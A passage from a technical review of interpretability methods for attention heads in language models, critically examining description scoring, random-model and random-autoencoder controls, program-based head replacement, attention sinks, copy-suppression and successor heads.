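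The weights therefore supply only the direction, and the description comes from texts. This gives up the main advantage of MAPS, which doesn't depend on the choice of texts. The description may now change with the corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with a neuron that looked different in each one. But it is based on the vectors the head receives in a running model, which MAPS can only approximate.

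Cho and colleagues discuss head 25 in layer 11 in most detail. Four of its directions have clearly related descriptions:

| Direction | What it responds to in the head | Description, shortened | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₂ | The token that attends | Celebrating festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| k₂ | The token attended to | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| −v₁ | The token whose content the head passes on | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
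| −v₂ | The token whose content the head passes on | Pumpkin spice and Halloween celebrations | 0.96 |

In the text that Cho and colleagues plot, the head attends strongly from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". They interpret this as copying the sense of Halloween to "pumpkin", so that the model treats it as a Halloween decoration rather than an ordinary vegetable. The descriptions support the first half of this interpretation, since they cover what the head matches and reads. They don't show what it writes, because none of the four describes an o direction. One way to investigate this would be to multiply the corresponding o directions by the unembedding, as Millidge and Black did with the directions they labelled.

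These four directions are not typical. Cho and colleagues picked them as examples and report using AI to help find suitable features. Across the whole model, many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that such directions may encode abstract or functional information that a description of the literal text can't capture. That is possible, but a direction could also score zero because it had no single meaning, because the explainer missed that meaning, or because the judge rejected every text.

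The scale of the scores is also uncertain. Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the F1 of random prediction without deriving it. With 8 activating texts out of 28, picking 8 texts at random would give an average F1 of about 0.29, tossing a coin for each text about 0.36, and accepting every text 0.44. A score of 0.3, about twice the stated baseline, is therefore no better than guessing. The reported 0.96 doesn't fit the stated set-up either, because with 8 activating texts a single mistake lowers F1 to 0.94 or less. The scores may come from a different number of texts or a different kind of average. High scores still clearly beat guessing, but small differences between scores mean little.

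### Signals between two tokens

If q₂ and k₂ are described separately, the reader has to combine them. Franco and colleagues describe both sides together. For one head on one prompt, their method finds what made the head attend from one token to another. It splits the residual stream into the contributions of all earlier components, measures each contribution along each singular vector of the query-key matrix, and removes the most influential contributions until the attention drops below a threshold. The removed contributions are called signals.

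They applied the method to 100 prompts of the Mary and John kind that Wang and colleagues had used. In one prompt, Jack and Kelly go to a garden and Jack gives a basketball to someone. Name mover head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly", partly because of a signal from head 8.6. The signal is described as "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence", and Kelly is the second of the two names. However, the printed examples behind this description are mostly code and formulas, in which a 2 follows a 1 or a Y follows an X. The description extends this pattern to people's names, which is plausible but goes beyond the examples.

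Franco and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for case studies like this one and two cheaper open models for the full set of signals. The pipeline finds the 40 pairs of tokens that match a signal most strongly in a sample of 10,000 texts from the Pile. One open model reads these 40 examples, with both tokens marked, and writes a description. The other then judges the strongest 20 of these examples and 20 random controls. It accepts an example only if every marked token fits the description.

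| Model | Signals | Median accuracy | Median precision | Median recall | Signals counted as interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 63% |
| Pythia 160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 31% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and Franco and colleagues quote 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders. The results for Gemma are weak. A recall of 0.80 with a precision of 0.58 means the judge accepted 16 of the 20 strongest examples but also about 12 of the 20 random ones. Many of these descriptions are probably so broad that they fit almost any pair of tokens.

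The explainer was told to report that a signal had no valid interpretation unless it was more than 90% certain of one, but it reported this for fewer than 1% of signals in each model. Between 37% and 69% of signals then failed the test. Similarly, in the MAPS study, GPT-4o often described patterns that people did not see.

### Testing on the examples used for writing

The judge's 20 positive examples all come from the 40 that the explainer has already read, so the explainer can raise the score by describing peculiarities of those examples, even ones unrelated to the signal. One description that Cho and colleagues print seems to do this, since it lists a particular substring, file extensions and abbreviations such as NY and TX. Such a list would match the examples the explainer read but might miss most new ones.

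An invented case shows how much reusing examples could matter. Suppose the judge accepts 17 of the 20 reused examples and 8 of the 20 controls, which are typical numbers for GPT-2 small. Counting the 12 controls it correctly rejects, its accuracy is 29/40, or 0.73. If it accepted only 12 of 20 fresh examples, with the same controls, its accuracy would be 24/40, or 0.60.

The change would also affect whether the signal counts as interpretable. Franco and colleagues use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large between the two groups if the judge were equally likely to accept examples from both. This probability is about 0.004 for 17 against 8, but about 0.17 for 12 against 8, which would be too high for the signal to count. The test accounts for chance in the judge's answers, but not for a description that the explainer fitted to the same examples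 used in the test.

We can't tell how large the effect is from the published scores, because all of them rely on reused examples. The reuse almost certainly raises the scores, so they are best treated as upper limits. Holding back half of the 40 examples for the judge would remove the problem at no extra cost. Cho and colleagues don't say whether the 8 activating texts in their test overlap with the 16 that the explainer read, so their scores may have the same problem.

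Using only the strongest examples is a separate limitation. A description of the 40 best matches may be wrong about the many more places where a signal is moderately strong, and those are often the places that matter in an ordinary sentence.

### Scores for a model that has learned nothing

Even with fresh examples, a high score shows only that the description matches the part's activations, not that the part does something the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by comparing trained models with models with random weights.

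They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they made one version by replacing all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and another by randomising everything except the trained embeddings and unembeddings. They also used each model as it was before training. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of every version. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and judged the descriptions by fuzzing.

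In the larger models, trained and random versions had very similar scores. In Pythia 70M, the random versions scored lower, so the method can sometimes distinguish them from the trained ones. Scores dropped to near chance only in another control, which kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

That last control suggests an explanation. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same token into much the same vector each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on one word, which is easy to describe. The scores are high because these features exist and the descriptions roughly fit them, but the regularity comes from the text rather than from training.

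Some of these descriptions are also too broad. In the version of Pythia 6.9B with trained embeddings and random weights, one feature in layer 12 is active on the word "small" in all of its strongest examples. The explainer described it as responding to adjectives of size, or to nouns described by their size. One example mentions an area for large dogs and one for small dogs, but the feature is active only on "small". A judge with this description would still do well, because few random texts contain a word for size. To catch the error, the test would have to include texts with "large" or "tiny".

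Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread increases in later layers of trained models but stays low in random models. Some features of the trained models respond to many different words and still have accurate descriptions, which makes them better candidates for something the model learned.

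### Scores for random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the subject model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. For each feature, an autoencoder has one direction in its encoder for reading the residual stream and another in its decoder for rebuilding it. They set either the encoder directions or the decoder directions at random and trained the rest. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and the results below are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

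| Version | What is random | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Rebuilding directions, which may move a little | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | Rebuilding directions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | Reading directions | 0.48 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each version of the autoencoder. To score each description, it then sorted 100 texts by whether they would activate the feature, which half of them did. Mean accuracy was 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. These results suggest that a good description score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

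But "soft-frozen" directions are less random than the name suggests. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. The encoder is also free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction is extremely unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.8 with any given true feature, but 0.6 could be enough to make it useful.

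The Frozen Encoder is the closest match to Cho and colleagues' method, which also fixes the reading directions in advance and describes the texts that activate them. With random reading directions, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for random directions, but far below the soft-frozen version's 0.88. Random reading directions would therefore be a useful baseline for singular vectors. If 30% of random directions in Llama 3.2-1B got good descriptions and 60% of singular vectors did, the difference would be evidence that the singular vectors are special.

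### The argument from the weights

Cho and colleagues cite both studies and acknowledge that high F1 scores therefore can't show that their directions are worth describing. They argue instead that singular vectors are important directions in the weights by construction, and that ablation confirms their function.

The first claim is correct in one sense, because among input vectors of length one, the matrix responds most to its strongest singular vector. But every matrix, even a random one, has singular vectors. A head in one of the randomised Pythia models also has a strongest direction, which affects its attention by the same algebra, though the head has learned nothing. Being a singular vector therefore shows that a direction can influence the head, but not that training gave it a meaning.

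A direction's influence in practice also depends on the vectors that reach the head. Cho and colleagues found that words with more specific meanings, measured by how much they change the model's answers to a set of questions, tend to align more strongly with the top k and v directions. This suggests that real inputs use these directions in a way related to meaning, but the result is about words with specific meanings in general, not holidays or any other described topic.

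For the ablation, Cho and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in head 25 of layer 11, which switches off one pair of directions and leaves the rest of the head unchanged. The attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened, as the descriptions of q₂ and k₂ would predict. In the numerical example above, setting λ₂ to zero would remove the 30 points the pair adds to the score.

The algebra guarantees part of this result. Setting λ₂ to zero subtracts λ₂ (x · q₂)(k₂ · y) from every score, so attention must change wherever two tokens match the pair. The experiment also confirms that "pumpkin" and "Halloween" match it in a real sentence, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. To show that the pair is specifically about holidays, Cho and colleagues would also have to find that this attention survives removing another pair, and that attention between unrelated words survives removing the holiday pair. Their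 individual attention plots don't show whether the model's predictions change.

Franco and colleagues have stronger evidence of this kind. When they removed the signals that their method had selected, all three models' performance at choosing the right name changed substantially. Removing random signals had a much weaker effect. This is good evidence that the models use the selected signals, but it doesn't support the descriptions of those signals, because the result would have been the same with any other description.

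Korznikov and colleagues give another reason for caution about causal tests. In their editing test, they change features at a word such as "Paris" so that the model places it in Japan, then check whether it still gives the right language for Paris. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did as well as the trained autoencoder, so this test doesn't distinguish them either. The scores of the other two random versions make them look better than they are, because an edit that changed nothing would fail the first half of the test and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect.

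An ablation can show that a direction matters, and a prediction test can show that its description fits the texts that activate it. A direction with a description needs to be tested both ways, with a separate random control for each test.

### Random and shuffled mapping tables

The same kind of control would be useful for the naming step in MAPS, for which Elhelo and Geva report none. The studies described above randomised the subject model, the autoencoder or the signals, but not a mapping table.

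One control would keep E and U and replace W_VO with a random matrix of the same rank. For Pythia 6.9B, researchers could use the version from Heap and colleagues, which has trained embeddings and random weights. They could build the mapping tables for its 1,024 heads and give GPT-4o the top 30 lines of each with the original prompt. The 62% rate for trained heads would be well above the baseline if GPT-4o described a pattern for 36% of the random heads, its rate when the students saw none. If the baseline were 60%, the survey would provide almost no evidence about what training had put into the heads.

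Another control would test whether a description depends on the mapping from inputs to outputs or only on the topic, by randomly pairing a real head's 30 input words with its 30 lists of outputs. For head 22.13, "retinal" might then come with "knee, knees, thigh", and "ACL" with "skin, dermat, skins". GPT-4o's description, that the head links medical terms to related medical terminology, would fit the shuffled list about as well as the real one. The more exact description, that the head maps a medical term to the part of the body it concerns, would fit the shuffled list worse.

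The two controls can give very different results, as a study of another method shows. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to predict properties of words, such as those people list for "dog", from the words' embeddings. On one set of properties, the F1 score was 0.25 for the real data, 0.10 for shuffled data and 0.01 for random noise. They overstate the result when they write that the shuffled data scored nearly as high as the real data, but it did score ten times as high as noise, so comparing the real data with noise alone would have made the method look much better than it is. A random matrix may be similarly easy to beat as a control for MAPS if most of what GPT-4o describes is a shared topic.

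Detection scoring could also be adapted to the table, without running the model. A judge would receive the description of a head, an input word that the explainer had not seen, and two lists of outputs for that word, one from the described head's row and one from another head's. It would then choose the list that belongs to the described head. Both lists are for the same word so that the judge needs the description. If the words were different, it could match "hepatitis" to "liver" from general knowledge. For the word "month", head 16.11's list might contain "year" and a copying head's list "month". A judge told that head 16.11 extends periods of time should choose the list with "year", but one told only that the head deals with time would have to guess.

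## Replacing a head with a program that a language model wrote

A sentence about an attention head can help a judge make predictions, but only a program can do the head's work. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write Python code that takes a text and returns a table of attention weights. They then ran the subject model with that table in place of the weights the head would have computed, and checked how well the model still predicted text.

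The programs explain the head's attention pattern, which MAPS leaves aside. In the formula Y = A X W_VO, a program's output replaces A, the attention weights, while W_VO stays the same. The explainer also works from attention patterns observed on texts, not from the model's weights. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the names MAPS produces, but the same kind of test could be built for those names.

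### From attention patterns to code

For each head, Hayes and colleagues ran the subject model on randomly chosen texts and kept the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights. A 40-token text has 1,600 weights, so this would leave 40, or about one per token. This selection keeps the prompt short but works best for heads that attend sharply to a few tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, its weights are large only near the start of a text, where the total is divided among few tokens. The explainer's prompt would then mostly cover the first few words.

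Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, read this summary and wrote code to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. An appendix also lists GPT-4o as writing programs. After one round of correction, the program went into a shared library. Hayes and colleagues then ran the library's programs on texts that the explainer had not read and gave each head the program that fitted it best, even if it was written for a different head.

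Such programs can be very short. *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, includes three of them. One makes every token attend to the next token. Another divides each token's attention equally among the punctuation marks after it, or makes the token attend to itself if there are none. Both make tokens attend to later ones, so they could suit BERT, which reads in both directions, but not GPT-2. The third uses an existing parser to link words that are grammatically connected, so part of the explanation is in the parser, which may itself be a trained network.

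The study covered BERT-base, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2 3B, which have 1,664 heads in total. The explainer wrote 1,664 programs, or one per head, for about $150, which is roughly nine cents each.

### Measuring the overlap

To compare a program's table with the head's, Hayes and colleagues use intersection-over-union (IoU). For two tables of weights, A from the head and Â from the program, it is

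IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens. The result is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place.

In the two-token text "She sang", the first token can attend only to itself. Suppose "sang" puts 0.7 of its attention on "She" and 0.3 on itself, and the program always attends to the first token.

| Attending token | Head: "She" | Head: "sang" | Program: "She" | Program: "sang" |
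|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sang | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The smaller values add up to 1 + 0 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.7, and the larger ones to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3. The IoU is 1.7 / 2.3, or 0.74. A program that made "sang" attend only to itself would get most of the second row wrong but would still score 1.3 / 2.7, or 0.48, because the first row is right whatever the program does. In a longer text, the first row affects the score much less.

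An IoU is easier to interpret when converted into m, the average fraction of their weight that the two tables share. Each row of both tables adds up to 1, so the IoU is m / (2 − m). In the example, the tables share 1.7 of the 2 units of attention, so m is 0.85.

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU | Share of attention in the right place at that IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 85% |
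| Llama-3.2 3B | 672 | 79% | 88% |

The abstract gives an average above 75% for these three models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The unweighted average of the three models' means is 74%, but the average over all 1,520 heads, most of which are in the two larger models, is 75.7%.

These figures are uncertain. In an appendix, Hayes and colleagues report lower means of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama, and none for Llama. They also describe the matches in Llama as generally moderate and those in GPT-2 as high-confidence, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's mean being ten points higher. BERT did worst, with low scores for most of its heads. Hayes and colleagues suspect that predicting a missing word from the words on both sides requires more varied and abstract attention patterns than predicting the next word.

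Scores also vary widely around the means. A substantial fraction of heads score below 40%, which means that their programs put more than two fifths of the attention in the wrong place. A high score, though, needn't reflect anything the model has learned. In an untrained transformer, attention scores are typically close to zero, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can see, and a one-line program would match that pattern nearly perfectly.

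### Running the model on programs

An error in the attention weights matters only if it changes what the model predicts, which replacing heads tests and measuring overlap does not. Hayes and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity rose by an average of 16% across the three models, equivalent to going from 10 equally likely tokens to 11.6.

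Performance on question-answering benchmarks held up at that level, and some models improved slightly when only a few heads were replaced. Performance fell when many heads were replaced, which Hayes and colleagues attribute mainly to heads whose programs fit poorly. They conclude that the method almost completely captures the role of up to 30–40% of heads.

A small rise in perplexity is not enough to support that conclusion, because the model might have tolerated any change to those heads. Hayes and colleagues therefore compared the right programs with programs from the wrong category and with deleting the heads. For a head that follows grammar, for example, a positional program would be from the wrong category. If it did as little harm as the right program, the model would not depend on the pattern that the right program describes. A check in the appendix weakens the comparison with wrong-category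 programs, because it failed to tell them apart from the right ones.

When a head contributes little, comparing its replacement program with deleting the head is a stricter test than comparing it with a wrong program. A wrong program can make the head copy information from irrelevant words, which is worse than having no head. The right program could then do much better than the wrong one without doing anything useful. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the small improvements in question answering may resemble the effect of pruning, or removing parts that a model doesn't need.

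### Programs written for other heads

For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%) and 703 of TinyLlama's 704 (99.9%), the best program in the library was one that the explainer had written for a different head.

If a head's own program were one of 1,000 equally suitable candidates, we would expect it to win by chance for 0.1 heads in GPT-2 and 0.7 in TinyLlama. It won for six heads in GPT-2, which is more than chance would produce, so reading a head's attention pattern did help the explainer somewhat. The single win in TinyLlama is close to the number expected by chance.

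A program can lose without being wrong, because many heads behave alike. If 200 programs all send most attention to the first token, the winner may be only slightly better than the rest. The percentages count how often a head's own program lost, but not by how much. They do show that a good final fit doesn't prove the explainer interpreted the head correctly. Much of the fit comes from the selection step, which could discard bad programs because every program can be run and scored.

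MAPS has no such selection, so a head keeps its name even if a name written for another head would fit better. If the same thing happened there as in TinyLlama, almost every head in the survey would have a better name among those written for other heads.

In a library of about 1,000 programs, one may fit a head partly by chance, so the texts used to choose a program shouldn't also be used to report its score. The winning program is only the best match in the library and may still fit poorly, so its name may not describe what the head does. In Llama, the same few programs win for nearly all heads, which Hayes and colleagues take to mean that the library contains the right family of patterns but not the specific variants.

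### Heads that attend to the first token

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend to some token. Many heads then attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Many of the heads that Hayes and colleagues could easily replace behaved this way.

A sink works as an off switch if the head's value vector at the sink token is close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that a head that puts all its attention on one position outputs only the value vector at that position, so its output is zero only if that vector is zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested this by setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head, and performance hardly changed.

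A program that sends all attention to the first token therefore does almost the same as deleting the head. The program may describe the head correctly, but the replacement test can't confirm this, because the model might also keep working with the head deleted.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how much such deletions harm a model's performance in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They ranked heads by their average attention to the marker that opens a text, removed the highest-ranked ones, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on passages from Wikipedia.

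| Model | Pruning ratio | Average accuracy, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 12.5% | 0.648, 0.641 | 10.2, 11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 0.649, 0.643 | 17.3, 19.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 25% | 0.716, 0.694 | 10.2, 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 25% | 0.673, 0.631 | 7.7, 20.6 |

Deleting the heads reduced accuracy only slightly in the first three models. If someone had replaced those heads with first-token programs, a result like this could easily be mistaken for successful replacement. Perplexity was more sensitive to the deletions, rising by 34% in the larger Gemma model and by 167% in Llama-3.1. Hayes and colleagues report a rise of 16% for replacing a quarter of heads. This suggests that replacing heads with their programs works better than deleting them, although the models and test texts were different, and the heads may not have been chosen in the same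 way.

Attention to the first token is also an imperfect sign that a head is idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 models. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy on a large multiple-choice exam within 1% of the original. The length of a head's output vector was the best measure for finding idle heads. First-token attention would have missed idle heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads. Some of the missed heads divide their attention among several tokens with small value vectors.

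Conversely, heads with similar attention patterns can have different effects. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that process sound and video, removing some heads improved performance while removing others with similarly strong sinks harmed it.

One reason may be that a head can be idle for most tokens and active for a few, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes. Hayes and colleagues mention that many heads in Llama mostly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. Suppose a head is active at one token in 20 and attends to the first token at the other 19. A program that always chooses the first token places 95% of the attention correctly, for an IoU of 0.90, but misses everything the head contributes. For such heads, the score should be computed separately on the tokens where the head's output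 is large.

### The same test for what a head writes

A matching test for MAPS would leave the attention weights alone and replace what the head writes. In symbols, the output would change from A X W_VO to

Y′ = A P

where each row of P is the vector that the description predicts for one token of the text. If the description is "maps countries to capitals", the row for "France" should raise the score of "Paris". Unlike the zeroing of relation heads, which only removes a group of heads, this would show whether the described operation is enough to do one head's job.

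In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) came close to such a test for a description that people wrote. They studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found, and proposed a more general role for it. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

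They first checked the weights, using a mapping table built from embeddings passed through the first MLP. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowers most when it reads that token. Then they ran the model and kept only the part of the head's output that matched the description. For example, when the head read "love", they kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of "love".

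To score the result, they measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The share of the head's effect explained is

1 − D_kept / D_removed

where D_kept is the change when only the described part remains, and D_removed is the change when the head's direct contribution is replaced by its average. If these were 0.019 and 0.10, the description would explain 81% of the effect. The actual result was 81.1%. It fell to 76.9% when McDougall and colleagues also restricted the head to reading tokens that the model was strongly predicting.

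Wrong descriptions can score well above zero on this scale. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many also scored above 50%. The score also drops when the measure is the absolute change in the model's loss, with the full description explaining 45% of the effect of head 10.7 rather than 76.9%.

Copy suppression is unusually easy to turn into a program because it gives exactly one output for every token. "Extends periods of time" is harder, because someone has to decide whether "week" should promote only "month" or also "year", and what the head should write after reading "pumpkin". An explainer could settle this by writing a function that takes a token and returns a list of output tokens. Researchers could then keep only the part of the head's real output that points towards those tokens, which avoids having to guess how strongly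 the head promotes them.

A vague description would have an unfair advantage in this test, because it permits so many outputs that most of what the head writes would be kept. Each description would therefore have to be compared with a list of the same length from another head's description. Shuffling the outputs and testing on input words that the explainer was not shown would be as useful here as in a prediction test.

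The test texts need to be chosen as carefully as the descriptions. A head that attends to periods of time can be tested only where it attends to words such as "week" and where removing its output changes the predictions. If a head has little effect on almost all of the text, D_removed is close to zero, and the share explained becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers. McDougall and colleagues tested only head 10.7's direct effect on the final scores, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's loss. The same test would reveal much less about early heads whose output is used mainly by later heads.

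## Whether one head has one operation to name

Copy suppression describes most of what head 10.7 of GPT-2 small writes, so a single name suits that head fairly well. Many other heads match several operations. If a head maps countries to capitals and also turns verbs into the past tense, naming it after either operation is correct, but someone who knows only about the capitals will wrongly predict what it does with verbs.

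### Heads that match several relations

Elhelo and Geva counted the heads that match relations from more than one of their four categories, such as algorithmic and knowledge. They included relations that a head suppresses.

| Model | Share of matching heads with several categories | Heads that promote capitals | Heads that suppress capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38% | 60 | 19 |
| Phi-2 | 29% | 17 | 8 |
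| Pythia 6.9B | 20% | 26 | 5 |
| Pythia 12B | 20% | 31 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% | 26 | 10 |

The shares leave out heads with several relations from the same category, such as country to capital and country to language. In GPT-2 xl, the 18 relations tested produced 435 matches, not counting suppression, on at most 250 heads. Heads that promote any of these relations therefore promote at least 1.7 of them on average. Counting operations not on the list would raise this number further.

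However, a head that matches several relations may perform only one operation. Many of the mover heads in GPT-2 medium, which copy names and colours, also match "country to capital", "country to language" and "year to following year". A head that copies loosely, promoting a word along with closely related words, could match all of these. The embeddings of consecutive years are probably similar, and the following year only has to be among the top ten outputs to count as a match. Such a head would be classed as both algorithmic and knowledge-based, though "copies loosely" would describe it better than either category.

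*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used no fixed list and found more heads with several tasks. It examined the features that each head of GPT-2 small contributes to. Only 14 of the 144 heads seemed to have a single task, which suggests that about 90% have at least two. The researchers warn that they may have missed a more abstract pattern that unites a head's features. They checked head 10.2 without autoencoders by writing texts for each of its two apparent tasks and ablating the heads of layer 10. Ablating head 10.2 did the most damage on both sets.

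Kadem and Zheng write that larger models appear to pack more functions into each head, whereas the shares in the table fall as models grow. Both can be true, because the table covers only 20 relations and Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads to spread them over. But Llama-3.1 8B also has a share of 11%, even though it has fewer heads than GPT-2 xl. Elhelo and Geva suggest that this may be due to how the model groups its heads. The models also differ in vocabulary and in the value of k, so the falling shares are weak evidence that heads in larger models are easier to name.

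### When a head uses an operation

Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small has a relation score of 0.88 for copying names, and its live scores on two prompts were 0.23 and 0.92. The weights are the same for both prompts, but the attention can differ.

Suppose the row for "Anna" gives "Anna" a score of 10, the row for "document" gives "document" a 4, and all other entries are zero. If the head puts 0.2 of its attention on "Anna" and 0.8 on "document", its output scores are 2 for "Anna" and 3.2 for "document". The head then fails the test for copying names, which requires the name to rank first. With 0.9 on "Anna" and 0.1 on "document", the scores are 9 and 0.4, and the head passes. The mapping table contains both rows, but the attention weights depend on the query-key matrix, which MAPS leaves out. Labeling the head "name copying" from the table therefore means only that it copies a name if it attends to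 one.

Researchers can also turn the query-key matrix into a table of token pairs, but that table would not be enough to determine when the head acts, because softmax makes each attention weight depend on every other token the head could attend to. If "Anna" scores 5 and the only other token scores 0, "Anna" gets more than 99% of the attention. If the other token scores 10, "Anna" gets less than 1%. Elhelo and Geva suggest adapting MAPS to the query-key matrix to find prompts that make a head perform one function rather than another.

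Most heads also attend to several kinds of position. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted attention into twelve operations by the attended token's position, such as immediately before the current token or 17 to 64 tokens back. Excluding attention sinks, the median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention. This is a problem for labels that describe where a head attends, such as "previous-token head", but less of a problem for labels that describe what a head writes, because a head could copy names from any distance.

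One kind of output can also serve several purposes. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) made individual heads in translation models attend almost entirely to chosen kinds of related words. Some heads improved translation for more than one kind. The researchers suspect that the output of these heads has a shared component that helps with several tasks. If so, a head can have one operation with several uses, and ablating it on different tasks would make it seem to have several operations.

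### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that map a word to the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". They identify these heads from the weights, using a table that includes the first MLP, as the MAPS tables do for most models. The test words come from eight sequences, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes on "Monday" if it scores "Tuesday" above every other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of all the words. Such heads exist in versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

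There is good evidence that much of this behaviour is one operation, although a list of relations could count it as eight. In Pythia 1.4B, the vectors for "2", "32", "second" and "February" share a component that represents a last digit of 2. Gould and colleagues replaced the component for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth", and the model's strongest successor head then promoted "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They failed for days and letters, so the shared component does not explain the whole behaviour.

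The researchers then tested how the same head helps the model on ordinary text. They took 128 random passages from the Pile and, at each position, replaced the head's direct contribution with its average. Where this made the prediction worse, they classified the case by the tokens the head attended to and the correct next token. Moving along a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit, and 28.7% came from cases that fitted none of their categories. The remaining third came from copying, predicting a later member of a sequence, and completing acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points (".

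"Moves one step along a sequence" is thus a correct and well-tested name, but it covers less than two fifths of this head's measured benefit. A slightly broader name, such as "promotes later members of a sequence, especially the next one", would cover more. The head's table gives later members of a sequence higher scores than earlier ones, which could explain why the head helps to predict "third" after "first". The head's acronym behaviour would still need a separate name. MAPS might detect that behaviour using its relation from a word to its first letter, but an explainer given 30 lines about numbers and months would not.

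### How general a head is

Elhelo and Geva propose two measures of how general a head's operation is, the skewness of its saliency ratios and its number of distinct outputs. For the second, they scale the columns of U to the same length, find the head's top output for each token in the vocabulary, and count the distinct outputs.

A head that maps every word to its first letter has few distinct outputs, while one that capitalises every word has many. The researchers' reference point for a general head is one that can output every capitalised token with a leading space. These tokens make up 25% of the vocabulary in GPT-2 xl and 16% in Pythia 6.9B. In both models, the number of distinct outputs generally falls across the layers, then rises slightly at the end. Skewness is also lower after the early layers, so the researchers suggest that later heads act on more inputs but map them to fewer outputs.

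The explainer's 30 lines are a very small sample of what a general head does. With five outputs per line, they contain at most 150 different output tokens, whereas 16% of Pythia's vocabulary is about 8,000 tokens. The small sample is enough if the head capitalises everything. But neither measure shows whether a head performs the same operation on all its inputs. A head that maps people to pronouns and all other words to their first letters would have few distinct outputs and still need two names.

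Choosing only the most salient tokens can also hide an operation. Suppose a head makes the embeddings of 100 medical terms five times as long and those of 100 place names four times as long, and leaves all others unchanged. The 30 most salient tokens would all be medical terms. GPT-4o could describe them perfectly, and every student could agree, without anyone learning that the head also acts on place names. Asking GPT-4o again would not help, because it would get the same list. One remedy would be to take several hundred salient tokens, group them by meaning and ask for a description of each group. The singular vectors that Cho and colleagues described are another way to get several descriptions of one head.

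### One operation in several heads

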